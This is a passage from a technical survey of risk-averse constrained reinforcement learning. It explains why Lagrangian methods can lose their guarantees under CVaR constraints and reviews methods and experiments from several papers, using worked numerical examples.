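*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based …* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) also leaves the degree of caution to be chosen after training. Zeng and Dixit use a CVaR constraint to train a family of policies for a four-legged robot, each with a different level of risk aversion. When the robot is in use, a bandit algorithm, which learns from repeated trials which option works best, selects a policy based on the returns of completed episodes. They tested the method in simulation on eight conditions that were absent from training. The method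 suits a designer who doesn't know how harsh the conditions will be, but the robot has to run some episodes with unsuitable policies before it finds a good one.

*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) extends tail-risk limits to planning with tree search, in which an agent simulates many possible futures before it acts. PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees hold with high probability and up to a small error.

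The main learning methods compare as follows:

| Method | Risk estimate | Constraint handling | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | CVaR from the threshold formula | Lagrange multiplier | Local optimum |
| WCSAC | CVaR of the remaining cost in each state, from a normal distribution (2021) or quantiles (2023) | Lagrange multiplier | None for the CVaR of whole episodes |
| SRCPO (Kim and colleagues) | Sub-risk of the whole episode, from predicted quantiles | Direct policy updates, with a sampler for the thresholds | Global optimum for finite tables with a strictly feasible policy; none with neural networks |
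| ORAC | As in WCSAC or SRCPO, with an optimistic correction during exploration | Lagrange multiplier | None, and costs may exceed the limit during training |

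## Why does the Lagrangian method lose its guarantee under tail-risk constraints?

Most methods for enforcing tail-risk limits use a Lagrange multiplier λ, which sets the penalty for each unit of cost above the limit. If the limit is on average cost, the right λ leads to the best reward the limit allows. There may be no such λ when the limit is on CVaR, because choosing at random between two policies that each meet the limit can break it.

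Let L(π, λ) = E[G] − λ(E[C] − ℓ) for a policy π. The method depends on how close the two sides of this inequality are:

max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) ≤ min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of L(π, λ)

The left-hand side is the constrained problem. If a policy breaks the limit, raising λ pushes L down without bound, which rules that policy out. For a policy within the limit, the lowest value of L is its average reward. A multiplier algorithm works on the right-hand side, looking for the best policy for a given λ and then adjusting λ. The difference between the two sides is the duality gap.

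### Why averages leave no gap

One can plot each policy as a point, with average cost on the horizontal axis and average reward on the vertical axis. For a given λ, the best policy is the first point that a line with slope λ touches as it moves down from above. If the upper edge of the set of points has no dents, every point on the edge touches some such line. If the edge has a dent, the lines touch the points on either side of it but never reach the policies inside.

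For average rewards and costs there are no dents. The reason is the occupancy measure d(s,a), the discounted frequency with which a policy visits state s and takes action a there. The average return is a weighted sum of these frequencies:

E[G] = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ d(s,a) r(s,a)

The same holds for the average cost. The possible occupancy measures are all the nonnegative solutions of one equation per state:

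Σₐ d(s,a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ p(s|s′,a′) d(s′,a′)

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The left-hand side is how often the agent is in s, and the right-hand side is how often it starts or arrives there. Because the equations are linear, any weighted average d of two solutions is also a solution. It is the occupancy measure of the policy that takes action a in state s with probability d(s,a)/Σₐ d(s,a). The set of occupancy measures is therefore convex, and so is the set of points on the chart.

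Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook on constrained Markov decision processes describes policies by their occupancy measures, which turns the problem into a linear program. Santiago Paternain and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that the duality gap is zero under Slater's condition, which requires that some policy stays strictly within every limit. The result is not obvious, because the average return is not a concave function of the policy, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. The problem is convex only when written in terms of occupancy measures.

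The theorem covers a general class of policies, and a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues showed that the duality gap is still approximately zero if the network is flexible enough. They also caution that a zero gap doesn't mean an algorithm can always solve the problem, since finding the best policy for a given Lagrange multiplier may be hard.

Convexity is sufficient for a zero gap but not necessary. In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) study agents that maximise their long-run average reward per step. In their setting, some policy can keep moving among all the states that matter in the long run, but other policies may get stuck in a few of them. The set of occupancy measures can then be non-convex, lacking some boundary points of a convex set but keeping all its corners. A linear function on the convex set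 always reaches its maximum at a corner, so the gap is still zero. It is unclear whether this extends to problems where no policy can connect all those states.

### The right price can still give the wrong policy

Even with no duality gap, the optimal Lagrange multiplier may not identify the optimal policy. Suppose an agent makes one choice between a slow action, with no reward and no cost, and a fast action, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 10. The limit on average cost is 5, so the best policy takes each action half the time. The optimal multiplier is 1, but at that value every policy gives the same value of the Lagrangian. The agent always chooses the fast action if the multiplier is slightly lower and the slow action if it is slightly higher, so training can swing between the two.

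The usual guarantees therefore apply to a mixture of policies, where the designer stores every policy from training and draws one at random for each use. The mixture meets the limit on average over the draw, but an individual policy may violate it by a wide margin.

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a mixture of policies. Its method adds a small bonus for randomness to the reward, which makes the best policy unique for each value of the Lagrange multiplier, and a small penalty that steadies the multiplier. The final policy then converges to within ε of the best reward and violates the constraints by at most ε. This takes on the order of 1/ε^3.5 policy gradient evaluations, so making the error ten times smaller takes about 3,200 times as many. A slower-paced version nearly solves the policy problem before each change to the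 multiplier. It needs on the order of 1/ε² evaluations, so the same reduction in error takes 100 times as many. Unlike most earlier guarantees of this kind, these do not require the agent to have some chance of starting in every state.

### Why mixing fails for CVaR

These arguments rely on a mixture's cost being the average of its parts' costs. Static CVaR lacks this property and isn't even a function of the ordinary occupancy measure. Suppose an agent makes two moves, each with a cost of 0 or 1. It can toss a coin to choose each move, or toss once and use the result for both. Either way, it takes each action half the time at each step, so the occupancy measures are the same. But at α = 0.5, the CVaR of the total cost is 1.5 with two tosses and 2 with one.

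Adding a running total of the cost to the state solves this part of the problem, because the augmented occupancy measure determines the whole distribution of costs, but the other part remains. Suppose α is 0.5 and the CVaR limit is 5. A steady policy that always costs 4 has a CVaR of 4. An erratic policy costs 10 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. The worst half of its episodes is split evenly between costs of 10 and 0, so its CVaR is 5. Both policies satisfy the limit.

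Now let the agent toss a fair coin at the start to choose between them. The cost is 10 with probability 0.125, 4 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.375. The worst half contains all the tens and enough fours to fill the rest, so the CVaR is

(0.125 × 10 + 0.375 × 4) / 0.5 = 5.5

which is above the limit. The threshold formula shows why. For each threshold t, the table gives the value of t + (1/α) E[(C − t)₊], and the CVaR is the lowest value over all thresholds:

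| | t = 0 | t = 4 | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady policy | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Erratic policy | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Coin toss | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

At each of these thresholds, the coin toss's value is exactly halfway between the two policies' values. But the steady policy does best with a threshold of 4 and the erratic policy with a threshold of 0, and the coin toss has to use one threshold for both. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, state the general result that CVaR is concave in the probabilities, because it is a minimum of functions that are linear in them, and that every coherent spectral measure is concave in them too. A mixture's CVaR is therefore never below the average of its parts' CVaRs and can be above both.

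This is consistent with the subadditivity of CVaR, which favours diversification. *Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022) distinguishes combining two random losses, which reduces variability, from rolling a die to decide which of two distributions applies, which increases it. If the two policies were investments, putting half the money in each would give a loss of 7 with probability 0.25 and 2 otherwise, with a CVaR of 4.5. A robot can't take half of each route, so it can only randomise between them.

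The concavity is harmless without constraints, because the agent has nothing to gain by randomising, but it matters when a constraint means the best policy has to randomise.

### When a gap appears

A non-convex set of acceptable policies makes a duality gap possible but does not guarantee one. Suppose the steady policy earns a reward of 0, the erratic policy earns 10, and the agent picks the erratic one with probability q. The average reward is 10q. The CVaR rises as 4 + 3q to a peak of 6 at q = 2/3, then falls to 5 at q = 1.

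With a limit of 5, q can be anything up to 1/3, or exactly 1. This set is not convex, but the duality gap is zero. The erratic policy has the highest reward and meets the limit, so maximizing the Lagrangian with a multiplier of zero selects it.

With a limit of 4.5, q can be at most 1/6, so the best reward is about 1.67. The multiplier version gives 5. The agent chooses the erratic policy, which breaks the limit, when the multiplier is below 10, and the steady policy, which has zero reward, when it is above 10. At exactly 10 both have an L of 5, while the best acceptable policy has an L of only 1.67, so the algorithm doesn't choose it at any multiplier. Drawing at random from the policies stored during training doesn't help either. If half of them are steady and half erratic, the CVaR is 5.5, which is worse than either policy alone.

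Chow and colleagues' convergence proof concerns local optima of the multiplier version, so it doesn't address this problem. Lee and colleagues say that work of this type has not shown a meaningful relation between that version and the original constrained problem.

One remedy is to fix the threshold before choosing the Lagrange multiplier. With t = 4, the formula is 4 + 3q for every q, which is linear, and a limit of 4.5 correctly allows q up to 1/6. For any fixed threshold, the problem is an ordinary CMDP over augmented states, with no duality gap if Slater's condition holds. The policies that meet a CVaR limit therefore form a union of convex sets, one for each threshold. With the limit of 5, a threshold of 4 allows q up to 1/3 and a threshold of 0 allows only q = 1. An exact method has to solve the problem for each threshold and then compare the results. Kim and colleagues' curves and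 sampler follow this order, and Lee and colleagues prove a similar partial result for per-stage risk.

### Averaging over the coin toss

Strong duality holds for a large class of non-convex problems with risk constraints. Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis (2022), in *Strong Duality in Risk-Constrained Nonconvex Functional Programming*, consider a decision maker who observes random conditions and responds with a single decision. One application is a wireless system that divides transmission power among users who interfere with each other. The conditions have two parts, H and U. The formulation averages performance over U for each value of H, then applies the risk measure to those averages.

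Their theorem requires the risk measure to be convex, which allows CVaR and coherent spectral measures but rules out VaR. Given H, no single value of U may have positive probability. Any policy that follows one allowed policy for some observations and another for the rest must also be allowed. At least one policy must satisfy every constraint with strict inequality. But performance can depend on the decision in almost any way, even discontinuously. A second version of the theorem relaxes the condition on combining policies and covers certain neural networks.

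The averaging step makes this possible. In the example, let U be the coin toss and H the chance event that decides whether the erratic policy costs 10 or 0. Averaging over the coin gives a cost of (4 + 10)/2 = 7 with probability 0.25 and (4 + 0)/2 = 2 otherwise. This is the same as dividing money between two investments, and it gives a CVaR of 4.5 instead of 5.5. When U serves only to randomise decisions, the problem becomes convex in the decision probabilities. The theorem also covers cases where U affects performance directly. The proof for these cases uses a generalisation of Lyapunov's convexity theorem, which shows that combining policies in the right proportions can achieve every intermediate level of performance.

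Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis also show that the averaging is necessary. They construct a problem with the mean and CVaR that satisfies their other conditions but has a positive duality gap when the risk measure applies to the unaveraged performance. This example contradicts an earlier version of their theorem without the averaging step, which they had restated in *Strong Duality Relations in Nonconvex Risk-Constrained Learning* (2023).

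The result does not apply directly to reinforcement learning. In the wireless problem, the decision does not affect the conditions, but in reinforcement learning an agent's actions change which states it reaches. Combining two policies at one step therefore also changes the probabilities of everything that happens later. Lee and colleagues describe the same difficulty in the dual form, where the set of reweighted probabilities available to the adversary depends on the policy.

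Averaging over the policy's random choices before measuring risk also changes what the limit means. In the two-step example from the WCSAC paper, the policy exceeds its limit in most episodes purely because of those choices, but after averaging it would seem to carry no risk. A designer who cares about the costs that actually occur can't accept this. Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis leave dynamic problems open.

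### Different worst cases for reward and cost

The dual form of CVaR connects tail-risk limits to robust constrained Markov decision processes, in which the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. A CVaR limit holds exactly when the average cost stays within the limit under every reweighting that multiplies probabilities by at most 1/α. In a robust constrained Markov decision process, the designer specifies a set of possible environments, and the agent maximises its average reward in the worst of them while keeping its average cost within the limit in all of them.

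Robust problems most closely match nested CVaR, where the adversary reweights the next states at every step. In static CVaR, the adversary has a single budget for the whole episode, so results on robust problems suggest the source of the difficulty but don't prove anything about static CVaR.

With one environment, E[G] − λE[C] is the average of a single combined return, G − λC, and one occupancy measure describes both terms. With several environments, the reward may be lowest in one and the cost highest in another. The two terms then involve different occupancy measures, so the linear argument no longer works. Maximising average reward under a CVaR limit leads to the same problem, because the reward depends on the true probabilities and the constraint depends on reweighted ones.

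*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in a home state but must also spend some time in an away state. When it tries to leave home, it succeeds with a probability somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and it returns after one step away. The worst case for the reward is 0.75, because the agent is away more often, and the worst case for the time-away requirement is 0.25.

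With a discount factor of 0.5 and a required discounted time away of 0.1, the paper's formulas give a best worst-case reward of 1.727, while the multiplier version gives 1.755. (The paper's own example requires a value of 1, which no policy can reach because the maximum is about 0.22.) The gap between the two rewards disappears if the probability of leaving is known exactly.

A gap this small might not matter in practice, and Ma and colleagues note that a positive gap does not rule out convergence to the best policy. They also cite Zhang and colleagues (2024), who prove strong duality for a different set of policies. But multiplier methods have another problem, which *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) calls gradient conflict.

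The example has two environments. Changing the policy in one direction improves the objective in the environment where it is worst and worsens the constraint in the other. With the right multiplier, the two gradients can cancel, so the algorithm stops even though a much better policy exists. With γ = 0.9, where each total cost can be at most 10, the algorithm can stop at a value about 1.7 worse than the best. This can happen even at the optimal multiplier, so closing the duality gap would not prevent it.

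### Searching without a multiplier

Ma and colleagues replace the multiplier with Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO). If the policy violates a constraint by more than a set tolerance, the update targets only that constraint. If the constraints hold but the reward has fallen below the best level recorded so far, the update targets only the reward. Otherwise, the algorithm stores the policy and updates the recorded level.

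After T updates, the worst-case reward is within an error of order 1/√T + c of the best, where c is the largest distance between two environments in the set. More training does not reduce c. For nested CVaR at α = 0.05, two reweightings can put all their weight on separate sets of next states, so c can reach its maximum, and the bound then guarantees little. In a grid world where the agent might slip, RRPO learned a long safe path while a non-robust method learned a short dangerous one. Neither method used a multiplier, so this test supports planning for the worst case but doesn't compare RRPO with the Lagrangian approach.

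Kitamura and colleagues proposed the epigraph form. In terms of rewards, the algorithm picks a target y and looks for the policy that minimises

max{ y − reward, cost − ℓ }

where the reward and the cost are both worst-case averages. If the minimum is zero or less, some policy reaches the target within the limit, and the algorithm raises y. Otherwise it lowers y. Each step halves the range of possible targets. The policy update follows only the larger of the two terms, so it never adds two conflicting gradients.

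This reformulation is exact, with no duality gap. In tests with five constraints and randomly generated environments, the method quickly found low-cost policies that met the limits, while the multiplier method, or the average of its policies, failed to do so in some settings. The 2024 paper also claimed to prove that the method always finds a nearly optimal policy, but a later erratum withdraws this claim.

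With the steady and erratic policies, an algorithm can miss a solution that exists. Suppose the CVaR limit and the target reward are both 5. The erratic policy satisfies both, with a reward of 10 and a CVaR of 5. An algorithm that starts with the steady policy and raises q in small steps stops at q ≈ 0.46, where the reward is about 4.6 and the CVaR about 5.4. It stops there because a higher q would exceed the limit by more, and a lower q would fall further short of the target. The algorithm would wrongly conclude that a reward of 5 is impossible within the limit.

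In *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove that similar traps exist in robust problems even without constraints. In an example with three states and two possible environments, a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 is better than all nearby policies, even though another policy has a worst-case cost of 0.1. They also prove that finding a nearly optimal policy for a robust constrained problem is NP-hard, even when the adversary chooses the transition probabilities independently for each state and action, so no algorithm can be both fast and reliable on every such problem unless P = NP. This result covers general sets of environments and does not show that problems limited to the reweightings allowed by CVaR are equally hard.

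The 2026 paper also identifies two conditions under which gradient descent succeeds. The first is that every policy has a single worst-case set of transition probabilities, and the second is that one function gives the worst-case value of every action in every state, as in ordinary Q-learning. A CMDP with limits on average costs meets the first condition because it has only one set of probabilities. But in a robust constrained problem, the epigraph search typically ends where the reward shortfall equals the excess cost. If the worst cases for reward and cost differ at that point, the policy has two worst cases and the first condition fails.

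## What has been achieved when the objective and the constraints are both risk-averse?

Two groups have developed methods that allow a risk measure in the objective and in every constraint. One method, from 2020, uses nested risk and computes a lower bound on the minimum cost when the transition probabilities are known. The other, from 2025, uses per-stage risk and works with ordinary learning algorithms, and its multiplier version provably matches the original problem under certain conditions. Neither paper's experiments test the combination well, because the constraint hardly matters in one and the objective is an ordinary average in the other.

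### Nested risk with a known model

Mohamadreza Ahmadi and four colleagues at Caltech and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory wrote *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* with Mars rovers in mind. A rover should avoid obstacles on terrain that its map shows imperfectly, and it should stay within its fuel budget even when things go badly. With one constraint, the problem is to

minimise ρ(C₀) subject to ρ(C₁) ≤ ℓ

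where C₀ is the discounted cost of collisions, C₁ is the discounted fuel use, and ρ is a nested coherent risk measure.

The Lagrangian is ρ(C₀) + λ(ρ(C₁) − ℓ). If ρ were the mean, the agent could merge the two costs into a single cost c₀ + λc₁ at each step and solve an ordinary Bellman equation. The risk of a sum is generally not the sum of the risks, but subadditivity guarantees that it is no larger:

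ρ(C₀ + λC₁) ≤ ρ(C₀) + λρ(C₁)

Ahmadi and colleagues therefore merge the costs anyway and accept an answer that may be too low. The merged cost has a nested Bellman equation, which they turn into an optimisation problem. The unknowns are the multiplier λ and a value V(s) for each state. The solver maximises V(s₀) − λℓ, where s₀ is the starting state, subject to

V(s) ≤ c₀(s,a) + λc₁(s,a) + γρ(V(s′))

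for every state s and action a. If ρ is the mean, every term is linear, and this is the classical linear program for constrained Markov decision processes.

For other coherent measures, ρ(V) is convex. The constraint keeps the solution below this curve, and the region below a convex curve is not convex. Each constraint is a difference between convex functions, so the problem is called a difference-of-convex program. The solver replaces the curved term with its tangent at the current guess, solves this convex problem, and repeats from the new solution. The tangent never lies above the curve, so a solution to the simplified problem also satisfies the original constraints. The result may be only a local optimum, but any values that satisfy the constraints give a lower bound.

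The method can't learn from experience, because computing ρ(V(s′)) requires the probability of every next state. The program also has one constraint for each state-action pair. A 20-by-20 grid with eight possible moves gives 3,200 constraints, which is manageable, but a robot with continuous sensors would need a different approach.

### A bound, not a solution

The proof in the follow-up paper, *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, shows that the method loses accuracy when it merges the costs, and again when it chooses the multiplier before the policy, as any Lagrangian method does. Both steps are exact for averages.

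A one-step example shows how large the losses can be. A rover chooses between two routes, and two kinds of weather are equally likely:

| | Collision cost | Fuel use |
|---|---|---|
| Risky route, weather 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Risky route, weather 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Careful route, any weather | 20 | 0 |

Let α be 0.5 and the limit on the CVaR of fuel use be 5. The risky route breaks this limit because its CVaR is 10 for both fuel use and collision cost. The careful route has a collision cost of 20. Choosing between the routes at random doesn't help, because the rover can take the risky route at most half the time, so the worst half of its collision costs are still all 20. The lowest achievable CVaR of collision cost is therefore 20.

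The ordinary multiplier version gives 15, at λ = 1, while the merged version gives only 10. On the risky route, high collision costs and high fuel use never occur together. At λ = 1 the merged cost is therefore 10 in either weather, so its CVaR is also 10, although the two separate CVaRs add up to 20.

The merged version reaches its maximum of 10 at λ = 0 and at λ = 2. At λ = 0 the rover ignores fuel and takes the risky route, which breaks the limit. So the theorem bounds the best achievable cost but doesn't guarantee that the resulting policy is good or even meets the constraints. The paper obscures this distinction by describing its results as "policies that lower-bound" the problem. The method also prescribes a single action in each state, but the best policy may need to randomise, even when all costs are averages.

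A designer with a known model can check the policy afterwards by calculating its nested risk for each cost separately. If the policy meets the limits, its collision risk is an upper bound on the best achievable value, and the gap between the two bounds shows how much improvement might be possible. The rover experiment did not include this check.

### The rover experiment

The simulated rover moved across a grid to a goal, sometimes slipping into a neighbouring cell. Hitting an obstacle cost 10, and each move used 2 units of fuel until the rover arrived. Obstacles covered a quarter of the grid. To imitate errors in the map, Ahmadi and colleagues included several small obstacles that could each shift by one cell with probability 0.2. They compared policies based on the mean, nested CVaR and nested EVaR, with α = 0.15 for the latter two. The table gives the number of failures in 100 simulations,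 where a failure was a collision:

| Grid | Fuel limit | Mean | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 50 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 × 15 | 10 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| 20 × 20 | 200 | 21 | 5 | 2 |

The risk-averse policies clearly hit fewer obstacles. Computing them took at most 10.5 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the policy that optimizes the mean. But collisions are part of the objective in this experiment, so the improvement is evidence for a risk-averse objective, not for combining one with constraints.

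The fuel limits had little chance to affect the results. With a discount factor of 0.95, total discounted fuel use can't exceed 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40, so the limits of 50 and 200 could never matter. The limit of 10 could matter, but it allows only five moves, because six use about 10.6 units. A rover that started more than five moves from its goal could not meet that limit.

### Related work in control theory

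Ahmadi and colleagues believed theirs was the first study of constrained Markov decision processes with coherent risk measures in both the objective and the constraints. In control theory, Sopasakis, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2019) had already studied a similar combination in *Risk-averse risk-constrained optimal control*. They minimised a nested risk under risk constraints on a scenario tree, which lists every possible sequence of random events over a fixed number of steps. Their method works with any coherent risk measure, but the tree grows exponentially. With two possible events per step, it has over a million branches after 20 steps.

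They also explain that nesting the risk in a constraint suits a designer who thinks the model may be slightly wrong at every step. Suppose the model gives an event probability 0.2 at each step, and a loss of 100 follows only if the event happens four times in a row, which has probability 0.0016. If the true probability per step is 0.25, the loss has probability 0.0039, more than twice as high. CVaR at α = 0.8 allows the adversary to multiply probabilities by up to 1.25. Applied once to the final loss, it gives 0.2, which is the expected loss if the loss has probability 0.002. Nested CVaR allows the same error at every step and gives 0.39, which is the expected loss under the true probability.

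But nested risk is hard to interpret, and the survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) suggests that this may limit its use in verifying autonomous systems.

*Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* extends the 2020 method to agents that can't observe the full state. An exact solution would need a value for each of infinitely many possible beliefs about the state, so the paper gives the agent a fixed number of internal memory states and alternates between evaluating and improving the resulting controller. The paper seems to be mistaken in treating the result as a lower bound on the original problem. Restricting an agent's memory can only raise the lowest cost it can achieve, so a lower bound for the restricted agent may not be one for an agent with unlimited memory.

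### Per-stage risk and modified rewards

Lee and colleagues avoid needing a known model by applying risk measures to the distribution of single-step rewards. Their results cover any optimized certainty equivalent, but they present the method for CVaR. The objective has a reward r₀, and each constraint i has its own reward rᵢ, whose CVaR must reach a required level.

Each reward also gets its own threshold tᵢ. The threshold formula turns the CVaR of rᵢ into the average of a modified reward:

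rᵢ′(s,a) = tᵢ − (1/α)(tᵢ − rᵢ(s,a))₊

With α = 0.3 and a threshold of 2, any reward of 2 or more counts as 2, and a reward of 1.4 counts as 2 − 0.6/0.3 = 0. The agent chooses all the thresholds together with the policy, and doing so does not change the problem.

The main technical advantage of per-stage risk is that the modified reward depends only on the current state and action, whereas static CVaR would require a running total for the objective and another for each constraint. When the thresholds are fixed, the problem is an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, with no duality gap under Slater's condition.

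The thresholds still have to be chosen. Lee and colleagues keep this search outermost:

maxₜ min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of L(π, t, λ)

This is called a partial relaxation because it swaps only the order of optimizing over the policy and the multipliers. It is exact if Slater's condition holds at the best thresholds and throughout some region around them. Requiring the condition in a surrounding region adds little, because the average modified rewards change continuously with the thresholds, so a policy that strictly satisfies the constraints at the best thresholds also does so at nearby ones. The main difficulty is that the best thresholds are not known in advance, so the algorithm searches over all possible thresholds and may settle on others.

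The result also holds approximately for neural networks. If a network can approximate any policy to within an error ε, the loss is of order ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100.

### The open question about duality

Lee and colleagues leave open "whether or not full strong duality holds unconditionally". A full relaxation would choose the multipliers first and then the policy and thresholds together. A small example shows that this can give the wrong answer.

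Suppose that a robot is always in the same state and chooses at each step between working and charging. Working gives a reward of 1 for the objective and 0 for the constraint, and charging gives the reverse. Both risk levels are 0.5, and the per-stage CVaR of the charging reward must be at least 0.5. Leaving out the factor 1/(1 − γ), the possible policies compare as follows:

| Share of steps spent working | CVaR of work reward | CVaR of charging reward |
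|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot can work at most a quarter of the time, so the best objective value is 0. In the full relaxation, always charging scores 0 + λ(1 − 0.5) and always working scores 1 + λ(0 − 0.5). The larger of these scores is smallest at λ = 1, where both equal 0.5. The relaxation gives 0.5 instead of 0, even though always charging more than satisfies the constraint. The partial relaxation gives the correct answer, with thresholds of 0 for work and 1 for charging. So some problems require fixing the thresholds first.

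The example also shows a weakness of the joint problem. Every policy that meets the constraint has an objective value of 0, so a robot that works a quarter of the time scores no better than one that never works. An agent with an average objective would prefer to work as much as the constraint allows. When a constraint takes up many of an agent's steps, a per-stage CVaR objective may depend only on those steps and not on what the agent achieves in the others.

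### A wrapper for ordinary algorithms

For fixed thresholds and multipliers, the Lagrangian is the average return from a single combined reward, so any standard algorithm can improve the policy. Lee and colleagues alternate between two stages. They run an algorithm such as PPO on the combined reward, then collect new episodes with the updated policy and use them to adjust the thresholds and multipliers by a small gradient step. The thresholds move in the direction that raises the Lagrangian.

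In one test, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper has to keep the CVaR of its speed below about 0.74 at α = 0.3. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. A step at a speed of 0.85 then counts as 0.7 + 0.15/0.3 = 1.2 toward the constraint, which is 0.46 above the limit, so the robot loses 0.46λ of reward. A step at any speed up to 0.7 counts as 0.7, so the robot gains 0.04λ.

The convergence theorem covers the search for thresholds and multipliers. It shows that the algorithm comes close to a stationary point, where small changes to the thresholds offer little further improvement, but not that these thresholds are the best. The number of iterations grows as 1/ε⁸ in the target error ε, so halving the error can take 256 times as many iterations. Each iteration also calls the policy algorithm.

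The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The policy algorithm always returns a solution whose gradients are within δ of those of an optimal policy. This leaves an error of order √δ that further iterations don't remove.
- The gradient estimates from an optimal policy are correct on average and have limited variance.
- The best value of the Lagrangian changes smoothly with the thresholds and multipliers.

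The last assumption is more restrictive than Lee and colleagues suggest. In the earlier example with a slow and a fast action, the best policy switches from one to the other when the multiplier passes 1. The gradient for the multiplier then jumps, which violates the assumption. As a remedy, they propose adding small random noise to the thresholds and multipliers, but this makes the bound much larger. The bound grows with the cube of a smoothness constant, which is inversely proportional to the size of the noise, so noise one tenth as large multiplies the bound by about 1,000.

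### What the experiments tested

All the experiments, including those in the appendix, maximise average reward under a CVaR constraint. They do not test the joint problem, although the theory covers it.

Four of the tests used navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, where a simple robot receives a cost of 1 for each step that violates a constraint. Lee and colleagues compared their method with ordinary PPO, which had no constraint. The table gives averages over the last ten evaluation episodes:

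| Task | PPO: cost | Constrained: cost | PPO: reward | Constrained: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The constrained agents avoided all violations in these episodes, with widely varying effects on reward. Reward fell by almost 90% in Button and by between a third and two fifths in Circle and Goal, but rose in Push. Lee and colleagues see the increase as a sign that constraints can guide an agent towards better behaviour. However, a constraint can't raise the best achievable reward, so the unconstrained agent in Push must have been far from optimal. With only ten episodes and no measure of spread, the increase could also be partly due to chance.

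Ten episodes also provide little evidence about rare failures. An agent that violates a constraint in one episode out of five would still complete ten episodes without a violation about 11% of the time.

More importantly, these tasks can't show any benefit from using CVaR. The cost of each step is 0 or 1, and the limit is 0. An average cost of 0 and a CVaR of 0 at any risk level both mean that the agent never violates the constraint, so the two limits are identical. No policy can have a cost below 0, so Slater's condition also fails and the exactness result doesn't apply. The multiplier can never fall, which may help explain the loss of reward in Button.

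Lee and colleagues point out that no other PPO-based method in the benchmark's published results reached zero violations. But a method that is allowed some cost doesn't have to reach zero. For instance, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, set a cost budget of 25 per episode on the same benchmark. When they tightened four kinds of constraint in the Goal task, the reward fell towards zero, but the CVaR of the cost at α = 0.1 stayed above about 130.

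The outcomes may differ because Tetteh and Fleming generated a new layout for every evaluation episode, whereas Lee and colleagues always returned the agent to the same initial state. An agent that always starts in the same place can learn one safe route. Lee and colleagues also used shorter episodes (500 steps instead of 1,000), so the starting state may not explain the whole difference.

The speed tests suit the method better. Four simulated robots had to keep the CVaR (α = 0.3) of their speed below half the top speed that PPO reached without a constraint. Because the simulator is deterministic, Lee and colleagues added small random disturbances to every action. The thresholds and multipliers settled around stable values, and each threshold matched the speed that the trained robot exceeded 30% of the time, as the theory predicts. The robots also moved more cautiously than unconstrained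 ones. But the tests included no agent with a limit on its average speed, so they don't show how much of this caution came from CVaR.

The method took some effort to train and tune. Training lasted between 5 and 18 million steps. The researchers tried step sizes from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ on two of the robots and chose the one that made the thresholds and multipliers converge. They set α to 0.3 partly to keep the problem solvable, so it's unclear how well the method works at levels such as 0.05.

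### Does earlier work lack a link to the original problem?

Lee and colleagues write that other work on risk-averse constrained learning, such as that of Chow and colleagues, has shown "no meaningful (let alone exact) relation" between the original problem and its relaxation. The claim is partly right, because the local optimum reached by Chow and colleagues' algorithm may be neither an upper nor a lower bound on the best achievable value. Ahmadi and colleagues had already made this objection to similar methods from 2014.

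But the claim is too strong in general. Solving any Lagrangian relaxation globally gives a bound on the original problem. Ahmadi and colleagues proved such a bound for nested risk in both the objective and the constraints, and showed that it is exact for averages. Lee and colleagues don't cite this work. For static spectral constraints, Kim and colleagues proved that their method finds the global optimum in small problems without using a multiplier.

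Fixing the threshold also removes the duality gap for static CVaR, so the exactness result is less specific to per-stage risk than the comparison suggests. In practice, the 2025 method's final value is not guaranteed to bound the optimum, because PPO finds only locally good policies. The method of Chow and colleagues has the same weakness.

Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis had left open the question about dynamic problems. The 2025 paper, which they co-authored with others, answers it for per-stage risk with fixed thresholds, but not for the risk of a whole return.

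### Little work since

Very little work has followed, and no paper from 2026 seems to combine a risk-averse objective with risk-averse constraints. Among the closest papers, *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) develops learning methods for nested risk, including mixtures of CVaRs and the mean, but without constraints. Mortensen and Talebi also study nested risk without constraints.

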